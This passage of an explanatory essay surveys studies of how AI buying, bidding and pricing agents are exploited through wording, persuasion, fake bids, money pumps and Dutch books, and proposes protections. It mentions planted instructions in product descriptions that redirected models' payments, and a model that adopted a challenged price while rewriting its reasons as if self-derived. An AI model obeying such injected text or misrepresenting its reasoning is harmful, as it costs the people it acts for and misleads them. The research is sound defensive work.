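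Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of the claims, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded only a little. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B, paid the dishonest businesses more often. Invented awards and popularity were especially effective on the small models. GPT-4o also responded more strongly to similar sentences in the price tests, although a shopper there had more reason to believe them.

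Some descriptions also contained text disguised as instructions to the customer's model. This differs from persuasion because a model that follows such text isn't evaluating the seller's claim. The text often redirected every payment from the weaker models, and a forceful version sometimes worked even on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model that resists sales talk may still follow hidden commands, so the two need separate tests.

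A fast reply was more effective than any sales pitch. Models accepted the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. This does the customer no harm if the proposals are equally good, but the customer overpays if a later one is cheaper. A business may then gain more from answering quickly than from cutting its price.

Sellers can also reach a model through articles that compare products. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly*, which Kumail Alhamoud of MIT presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces FramingBench, a benchmark covering ten kinds of product. The researchers rewrote such articles with 19 techniques from advertising and communication research, without changing the product specifications, and asked seven models, including GPT-5.4, to rank the products. The rewriting changed the rankings of all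 seven models, and the strongest technique put a chosen product first in 76% of cases.

The 76% figure is more impressive the longer the list, because a product picked at random would come first half the time in a list of two and a tenth of the time in a list of ten. Two articles with the same specifications can also differ in the reviewer's opinion, which is information that a reader who has never used the product may sensibly give some weight. The finding is more troubling if the reviewer has an undisclosed interest in the product, because the model then treats an advertisement as independent advice.

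### Labels on contract terms

A seller can also steer buyers by choosing which version of a contract to present as the default. Suppose a basic contract costs $100 and one with a longer guarantee costs $110. The seller can present the basic contract as the default and the longer guarantee as a $10 upgrade, or the contract with the longer guarantee as the default and the basic one as a $10 saving. The buyer's options and their prices are the same either way.

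Engel (2024), in *The Negotiation Trap*, tested such labels on GPT-4o. The supplier always earned more by offering a choice of terms than by offering everyone the same contract. The extra profit was larger when the least protective version was the default and better protection was presented as an "upgrade" than when the most protective version was the default and weaker protection was presented as "savings".

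Offering a choice is profitable even with neutral labels, because customers who care more about protection will pay more for it. Their choice also hints at how much they would pay for the product itself, and the supplier earned still more when it could set the price after seeing the choice. In that case, a model that picks the "upgrade" may get the right contract for its owner but also show the seller that it can charge more.

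### "Are you sure?"

Companies also ask models what price to charge, and the person asking may already have a figure in mind. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef collected more than 350,000 recommendations from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model received a detailed description of a product that cost $12 to make and recommended a selling price. The researchers also gave it a suggested price, attributed to an intern, a manager or a well-known consulting firm. The models saw this suggestion either before answering or afterwards, as a challenge to the price they had just recommended.

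A consulting firm may know something about the market, so giving its figure some weight is reasonable. Claude generally gave more weight to more credible sources. GPT-5.4 Mini did so mainly when the suggested price matched its own, and otherwise its answer depended mostly on the suggested price. Both models gave less weight to less plausible suggestions when they had not yet committed to an answer.

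The timing of the suggestion is a better test of bias, because the same price from the same source is no better evidence after the model has answered than before. Yet after a single follow-up, Claude often dropped its recommendation, adopted the suggested price almost exactly, and rewrote its reasons as if it had arrived at the new price by itself. GPT-5.4 Mini changed its answers more cautiously.

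Claude gave way further when the challenge was repeated, even though repetition adds no evidence. When the suggested price was far from Claude's own but still plausible, Claude's answers split between the suggested price and prices near its original recommendation, with very few in between. A model weighing evidence would be more likely to choose a price in the middle.

Claude was most resistant to a suggested price that would lose money. After repeated challenges, it still resisted in 87% of unresolved conversations when the suggested price was $10, but in only 19% when it was $160, although that price was just as hard to defend. The model can reject $10 by comparing it with the stated cost of $12. To reject $160, it has to rely on its own estimate of what customers will pay, which may be easier to change. GPT-5.4 Mini resisted both extremes about equally. Making the product description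 vaguer, or leaving out costs and profit targets, changed the overall results little for either model.

### Begging and insults

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) tested whether emotional messages could win money from a late-2023 version of GPT-4. A copy of GPT-4 with no special instructions played against another copy with a persona, which was told either to fake desperation and beg or to be cunning and insult the other player. Each pairing played each game 80 times.

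In one game, the ordinary copy started with $100, and the two copies had to agree on a split or both get nothing. Without a persona, the second player never got more than half. The insulting player got more than half in 82% of the games that did not end in a tie, but its average winnings stayed at about $49. Games without an agreement count as ties, so the 82% excludes the games in which the tactic left both players with nothing. A player who gets $65 in three games out of four and nothing in the fourth also averages about $49.

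Giving more to an insulting opponent can be reasonable. The insults carry no information about the $100, but they may signal that the opponent would rather lose everything than accept an even split, and the failed negotiations suggest that this was sometimes true. Begging worked better, and in some games it raised the desperate player's winnings by about 20%. In a game about buying and selling an object, the desperate buyer pleaded that its funds were very limited. This is cheap talk, since a rich buyer gains as much from saying it as a poor one, and a seller who can't check the claim should keep the price the same.

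## When the sensitivity can be exploited

A model whose bid changes with the wording is exploitable only if three conditions hold: the change costs the model's owner money, another party gains from it, and that party controls the wording and can predict which way it will move the bid. Most of the errors that experimenters have found in second-price auctions don't meet all three conditions, which are much easier to meet in bargaining.

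### What a wrong bid costs

The expected loss is the money a participant forgoes on average by its actual choice compared with its best choice. Suppose a bidder with a private value of v faces two rivals who bid their own values, spread evenly from 0 to V. Both rivals bid below h with probability (h/V)², so the highest rival bid h has a density of 2h/V². A bidder who bids v earns v − h whenever h is below v, which gives an average profit of

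∫₀ᵛ (v − h)(2h/V²) dh = v³/(3V²)

With values up to $49 and v = 40, this is $8.89.

Now suppose the bidder bids v − d. Nothing changes when h is below v − d or above v. When h falls in between, the bidder loses an auction it should have won and forgoes v − h. Writing x for that amount, the expected loss is

∫₀ᵈ x × 2(v − x)/V² dx = (vd² − 2d³/3)/V²

A bidder who bids v + d also wins the auctions in which h is between v and v + d, and overpays by h − v in each. The same steps give an expected loss of (vd² + 2d³/3)/V², as long as v + d is no more than V. Bidding too high costs slightly more than bidding too low by the same amount, because the highest rival bid is more often just above v than just below it.

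The table applies these formulas at a value of 40 to errors as large as the average ones that Zhu and colleagues found.

| Bid | Where an average error of about this size occurred | Expected loss | Share of the $8.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.30 too low | Older models with the payoff tree | $0.03 | 0.3% |
| $3.20 too low | Older models with the ordinary rules | $0.16 | 1.8% |
| $8.70 too low | Claude Sonnet 5 with the menu restatement | $1.08 | 12% |
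| $8.40 too high | Claude 3.5 Haiku with the risk-seeking persona | $1.34 | 15% |

Small errors cost a bidder little because they matter only if a rival's bid falls between the bidder's bid and value, and even then the loss is at most the difference between the two. The loss therefore grows roughly with the square of the error. An error of $8.70 is about seven times as large as one of $1.30 and costs 39 times as much. The payoff tree removed 60% of the older models' average error, but at a value of 40 this saves a bidder only about 13 cents.

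A loss calculated from the average error can be too low. If half of a model's bids are exact and half are $6.40 too low, the average error is $3.20, but the expected loss is $0.30, compared with $0.16 if every bid were $3.20 too low. Sonnet 5's errors were probably uneven too, since many of its plans recommended bidding two thirds of value. At a value of 40, that means bidding $13.33 too low, for an expected loss of $2.30. Against truthful rivals, a bidder that follows this rule loses 7/27 (26%) of its expected profit, whatever its value.

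Bargaining offers no such protection, so a buyer who agrees to pay $8.70 more loses the full $8.70, and the seller gains it. When a GPT-4o seller made a high opening offer and the price of the apartment rose from $2,150 to $2,450, the buyer paid the full extra $300.

### Who gains from a wrong bid

Suppose again that a bidder has a value of 40 and the rivals bid 25 and 35. A bid of 40 wins at a price of 35. If the bidder bids 31.30 instead, the rival with a value of 35 wins and pays 31.30. The bidder loses a profit of 5, the seller receives 3.70 less, and the rival gains that 3.70.

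Overbidding benefits the seller instead. If a bidder values the item at 40 and its rivals bid 25 and 45, a bid of 40 loses and the higher rival pays 40. A bid of 48.40 wins at a price of 45, so the bidder loses 5, the seller receives 5 more and the higher rival misses a profit of 5.

We can average over all the rivals' possible values. If the two rivals bid truthfully and the third bidder bids b, the expected price is

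V/3 + b²/V − 2b³/(3V²)

The rivals' combined gain equals the seller's loss, and vice versa. The bidder's own loss is no one else's gain, because it comes from the item going to someone who values it less.

| Bid at a value of 40 | Bidder | Seller | Two rivals together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.30 too low | −$0.03 | −$0.41 | +$0.41 |
| $8.70 too low | −$1.08 | −$3.40 | +$3.40 |
| $8.40 too high | −$1.34 | +$1.44 | −$1.44 |

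The result changes again if all the bidders misread the same text in the same way. If three copies of a model each bid two thirds of their value, the bidder with the highest value still wins, but the average price falls from $24.50 to $16.33. The bidders together gain an average of $8.17 at the seller's expense. A seller who described its auction with the menu restatement would lose a third of its revenue if all three bidders misread it the way Sonnet 5 did.

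A seller gains far more from an overbid if it can add a fake bid. Suppose the seller knows that a bidder with a value of 40 will bid 48.40, and enters a fake bid of 48.39. The average price rises from $32.66 to about $48.39, and the bidder loses $8.19 per auction on average instead of earning $7.55. Fake bids also hurt truthful bidders, since a fake bid of 39.99 would take almost all the profit from a truthful bid of 40. But a truthful bidder can't lose money, because it never pays more than the item is worth to it.

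The trick requires an accurate forecast of the model's bid. If the fake bid is even a cent higher, the seller wins its own item and sells nothing. eBay forbids false bids, but a seller could do much the same with a secret reserve price of 48. An announced reserve would be less useful, since a model that sees a minimum price of 48 next to its own value of 40 may stay out.

### Who controls the words

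The party who writes the words often doesn't gain from the shift they cause. The seller usually writes the description of the rules, but the menu restatement of those rules lowered Sonnet 5's bids, which would have helped rivals. The risk-seeking persona raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's bids, which would have helped a seller, but the bidder's owner usually writes the persona. An outsider therefore can't easily make money from either of these large shifts.

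To exploit a bidder through the rules alone, a seller needs wording that raises bids above value. The gain frame told bidders that they could not lose money, but it raised the older models' average bid by only 16 cents and left it well below value. When models underbid, clearer wording benefits both the seller and the bidder. At a value of 40, raising a bid from $3.20 below value to $1.29 below value earns the bidder about 13 cents and the seller about 67 cents.

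A seller also has to know whether a text will raise or lower bids. The menu restatement had no effect on GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini, so a seller who doesn't know which models will bid can't predict the result. But anyone can rent the popular models and test a text on them thousands of times before using it. These tests could give precise forecasts, since some models often give the same bid whenever they see the same prompt and value. The seller's main obstacle is that it normally can't see the prompt a bidder's owner has written.

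A false statement about the rules would be a more direct attack than a reworded description. Zhu and colleagues have run exploratory tests of false safety statements on newer models, but have not yet released the results.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

Someone who can put several questions to the same model may be able to exploit two conflicting answers without influencing either one. Philosophers illustrate this with the money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave a person worse off. Gustafsson (2022) gives the standard example in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They start with A, trade it for C, trade C for B, and then pay a small sum to trade B for A. They end up with what they started with and less money.

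A preregistered experiment in 2026 looked for a similar conflict between choosing and pricing. It made 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5, each in a fresh session. In 28 pairs of gambles, one offered a good chance of a small prize and the other a small chance of a large prize. Each model chose between them in one session and named a selling price for each gamble in two others.

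If c is the share of answers that choose the safer gamble, and r is the chance that the model prices the safer gamble higher (counting a tie as half), the rate of disagreement is

c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r

For example, if a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, its choices and prices disagree in 59% of possible pairings (0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35). However the answers are paired, at least 45% of the pairs disagree, because the two shares differ by 45 percentage points.

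| Average over the four models | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total disagreement | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Least possible disagreement | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The total of 48.4% alone could come from random answers, which would score about 50%. But random answers would fall equally into the first two rows, and the first was about four times as common as the second. The models also rarely contradicted themselves when one gamble was clearly better than the other. More reasoning reduced the disagreement in all four models, most in Claude and least in GPT-5.5, but much of it remained.

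To see how a trader could profit, suppose the safer gamble is an 80% chance of $5 and the riskier one a 20% chance of $20. Both are worth $4 on average. The model prices the safer gamble at $4 and the riskier one at $5, but chooses the safer one when it compares them directly.

1. The trader sells the model the riskier gamble for $4.90.
2. The trader offers to swap it for the safer gamble, and the model accepts.
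3. The trader buys the safer gamble back for $4.10.

The model again has no gamble, but it has 80 cents less than at the start. The trader made this profit before anyone played either gamble, so it carried no risk, and the trader can repeat the trades.

No such trades took place in the experiment, and the profit depends on several assumptions. The models named selling prices, so the trader has to assume that a model would also buy at those prices. A model that would sell the riskier gamble for $5 but pay only $3.90 for it would refuse the first trade. The model also has to be consistent enough to give the answers the trader needs three times in a row. Its owner has to let it trade repeatedly without a limit or a record of past trades.

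People make the same mistake. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic documented these reversals in the 1970s. In one of their interviews, a volunteer firmly preferred bet B but priced it at 400 points and bet A at 550. The interviewer pointed out the contradiction and then proposed a "money pump game", in which the volunteer could lose up to 150 points per round at those prices. In many later experiments, people reversed their preferences less often as they gained market experience, including in some markets where experimenters took money from them this way. A model that starts every session afresh doesn't have such experience to learn from.

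A person who sees all the trades coming could refuse the first one, or make a plan and stick to it. Gustafsson argues that foresight defeats only the standard version of the money pump, and that other versions work even on people who look ahead. For a language model, it matters more in practice whether it knows about the other trades.

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that anyone can money-pump a language model because of how it produces text. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether A is true, 0.4 for B, and 0.8 for "A or B". These figures are consistent if A and B can't both be true. But a model that always outputs its most likely answer will say no to A, no to B and yes to "A or B". Goldstein argues that choices between actions have the same problem, because picking the most likely description of an action is different from picking the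 action with the best expected result.

Goldstein grants that a model may avoid the problem within a single conversation, where it can read its earlier answers. The argument also depends on the model's probabilities being spread across several answers. If a model works out the best bid in writing and then gives "40" a probability close to 1, the conflict can only be small. GPT-5 bid in roughly this way in the second-price auctions.

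### Betting against a model's probabilities

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a profit by exploiting the other side's inconsistent probabilities. A money pump similarly exploits inconsistent preferences. Andrews (2026) reports in *Revealed Rationality* that Chadwick and colleagues built both against language models in 2025.

The profit available from exploiting a model varies widely. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. In one set of answers, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 for the two combined. A trader could bet on each of the smaller ranges and against the combined one at the model's odds. If each winning bet pays a third of a dollar, the guaranteed profit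 is (0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833)/3, or about 1.1 cents.

Across 100 combinations of stock and date, the largest guaranteed profit averaged 0.2 cents per dollar staked against gpt-oss-120b, the most consistent model, and 19.9 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Nobody could trade at these odds, so the profits only measure how inconsistent the models are. They need to be stated per dollar because, as *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out, doubling every stake in a Dutch book doubles the guaranteed profit.

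Irrelevant remarks made gpt-oss-120b's answers less consistent. Andrews and Sarkar added seven notes, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Most of the notes significantly raised the guaranteed profit, some roughly tenfold. One of the notes that raised it most said that the person's gut feeling was about 70%. Even a forecaster that gave this note some weight should have kept its answers consistent.

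A trader who chooses the wording of each question can make a guaranteed profit from a model whose answers depend on wording. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proves that a model can be inconsistent across languages or formats even if it has learned its training text perfectly. If one context in that text is associated with a claim being true and another with its being false, such a model gives the claim probabilities of (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2 in the two contexts, where ρ is the strength of the association. With ρ = 0.2 these are 0.6 and 0.4. The trader buys a bet on the claim at 0.4 in one language, sells it at 0.6 in the other, and keeps 0.2 whether or not the claim is true. The trader doesn't need to know the truth or which wording usually raises the model's probability, because it can ask in both languages before choosing where to buy and where to sell.

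This sensitivity cannot be exploited in the same way in a sealed-bid auction, because each bidder bids only once and cannot be made to sell at its own bid. The risk is greater for a dealer whose model quotes prices to buy and sell all day to anyone who asks.

### Stronger models against weaker ones

In bargaining, the opponent writes much of what a model reads and profits from the model's concessions. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, measured how much a weaker model loses. Nine models haggled over real electronic devices, vehicles and properties. The seller knew the wholesale cost, the buyer had a budget, and both knew the retail price.

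The baseline is a negotiation with DeepSeek-R1 on both sides. Replacing the buyer with GPT-3.5 or Qwen2.5 7B raised the average price by about 2%, and replacing it with Qwen2.5 14B raised it by about 1%. Weaker sellers took a larger loss. When one of the same three models sold to DeepSeek-R1, the price fell by 6.9% to 14.1%, and by 9.5% on average. The sellers' profits fell by a larger percentage than the price because their costs stayed the same. The average price was over $1.4 million, so a few properties dominate the figures.

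Ríos and colleagues found a wide gap between newer models in a game about splitting $100. When Gemini 2.5 Pro made the first proposal to GPT-4.1 mini, it kept $83.35 on average. But the split alone does not show that GPT-4.1 mini made a mistake, because a player who would otherwise get nothing may be right to accept about $17.

The best evidence from real trades is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings, then exchanged the goods. The company ran four versions of the market at once and, in two of them, randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People did not notice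 the disadvantage of having Haiku, and rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

Project Deal offers partial evidence on how much of these gaps is due to wording, because some people had told their model to bargain hard. Buyers who gave this instruction paid 56 cents more, a difference well within chance (p = 0.78). Sellers who gave it received about $6 more, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. The model mattered more than the owner's instructions in this market, though the comparison is weaker because people chose their own instructions. Anthropic also notes that a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra found that people's prompts did affect their results.

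None of this isolates the effect of the opponent's words. A stronger model might win because it writes more persuasively, or because it opens at a better price and concedes more slowly. An experimenter could separate the two by replaying the stronger model's offers to the same buyer with everything but the price removed.

One weakness in the transcripts that Zhu, Sun and colleagues read does depend on wording. Sellers asked buyers for their budget, and many buyers revealed it, although their instructions said to do so only if necessary. Some sellers then moved their price towards that figure, even when it was above the retail price, and the buyers accepted. This meets all three parts of the test, because the buyer paid more, the seller received the extra money, and the seller chose a question with a predictable effect. GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the DeepSeek models did not overpay in this way.

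The budget may also have affected discounts without the seller doing anything. Buyers got discounts almost 9 percentage points larger with the smallest budgets than with the largest. Part of that gap is automatic, since a buyer who can't afford the retail price can only agree to a discount. But buyers with ample budgets also tended to accept the first offer they could afford.

### Protections

An auction platform could require every seller to describe the rules in the same official text. This would stop anyone who might profit from the wording from choosing it, but it would not make the bidders less sensitive to wording. A badly chosen text, such as the menu restatement, could mislead many bidders at once. The platform would need to test its text on the models that bid, and test it again when new models appear.

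Changing what the bidder has to do may work better than changing the description. Zhu and colleagues also ran an auction in which the price rises and each bidder says whether to stay or leave, so a bidder only has to compare the current price with its value. Gemma 3 27B's average error fell from $5.30 below value to $0.30, and GPT-4o's fell from $3.30 to $0.50. The other two older models improved less. Wording still mattered. Claude Sonnet 5 left the rising-price auction an average of $0.49 from its value under one description and $2.12 under another.

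An owner who can't choose the rules could reword them in several ways, ask the model for a bid under each wording and average the bids. Suppose the bids are $2 too low on average across wordings, with a standard deviation of $4 between them. At a value of 40, ignoring the small cubic term, the expected loss from using one wording is 40 × (2² + 4²)/49², or 33 cents. Averaging ten wordings reduces it to 40 × (2² + 4²/10)/49², or 9 cents, but doesn't remove the $2 average error. If the model might completely misread one version, the median is safer than the average.

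Asking the same question repeatedly is much less useful. When Andrews and Sarkar averaged five answers to each question, gpt-oss-120b became only slightly more consistent, because it gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. They did not average over paraphrases. Asking all 14 related questions in one prompt removed nearly all the inconsistency, which suggests that an owner whose model both makes choices and sets prices should have it do both in the same session.

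If code computes the bid, the model no longer does the arithmetic, but it still has to identify the auction. Sonnet 5's arithmetic was correct, and a program given its label, "first-price auction", would have returned the same wrong bid. A safer design has the model translate the payment rule into code line by line, without naming the auction. The menu restatement sets the price to "the highest bid placed by any other player", which becomes a one-line function. The program can then try bids of 30, 40 and 50 against many possible rival bids, as in the table of the two auctions, and find that 40 is never worse. The models that Zhu and colleagues tested answered with a short plan and a number, without such a program, so their results do not show how well this would work.

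Code is more clearly useful for enforcing a limit. The buyers in the study by Zhu, Sun and colleagues had instructions to stay within their budget, but Qwen2.5 7B exceeded it in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3% and even o3 in 2.7%. A program that checks the price before the model can accept would block all of these deals, though it would not stop a model from overpaying within its budget. If only the program knows the budget, the model also can't reveal it to the seller.

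Warnings are the easiest protection to add and probably the least reliable. They recovered only part of what buyers lost to high opening prices, and many buyers revealed their budget despite being told to keep it secret. Well-meant advice can also make a model's answers worse. When Andrews and Sarkar gave gpt-oss-120b a sensible three-step forecasting procedure, its answers became much less consistent.
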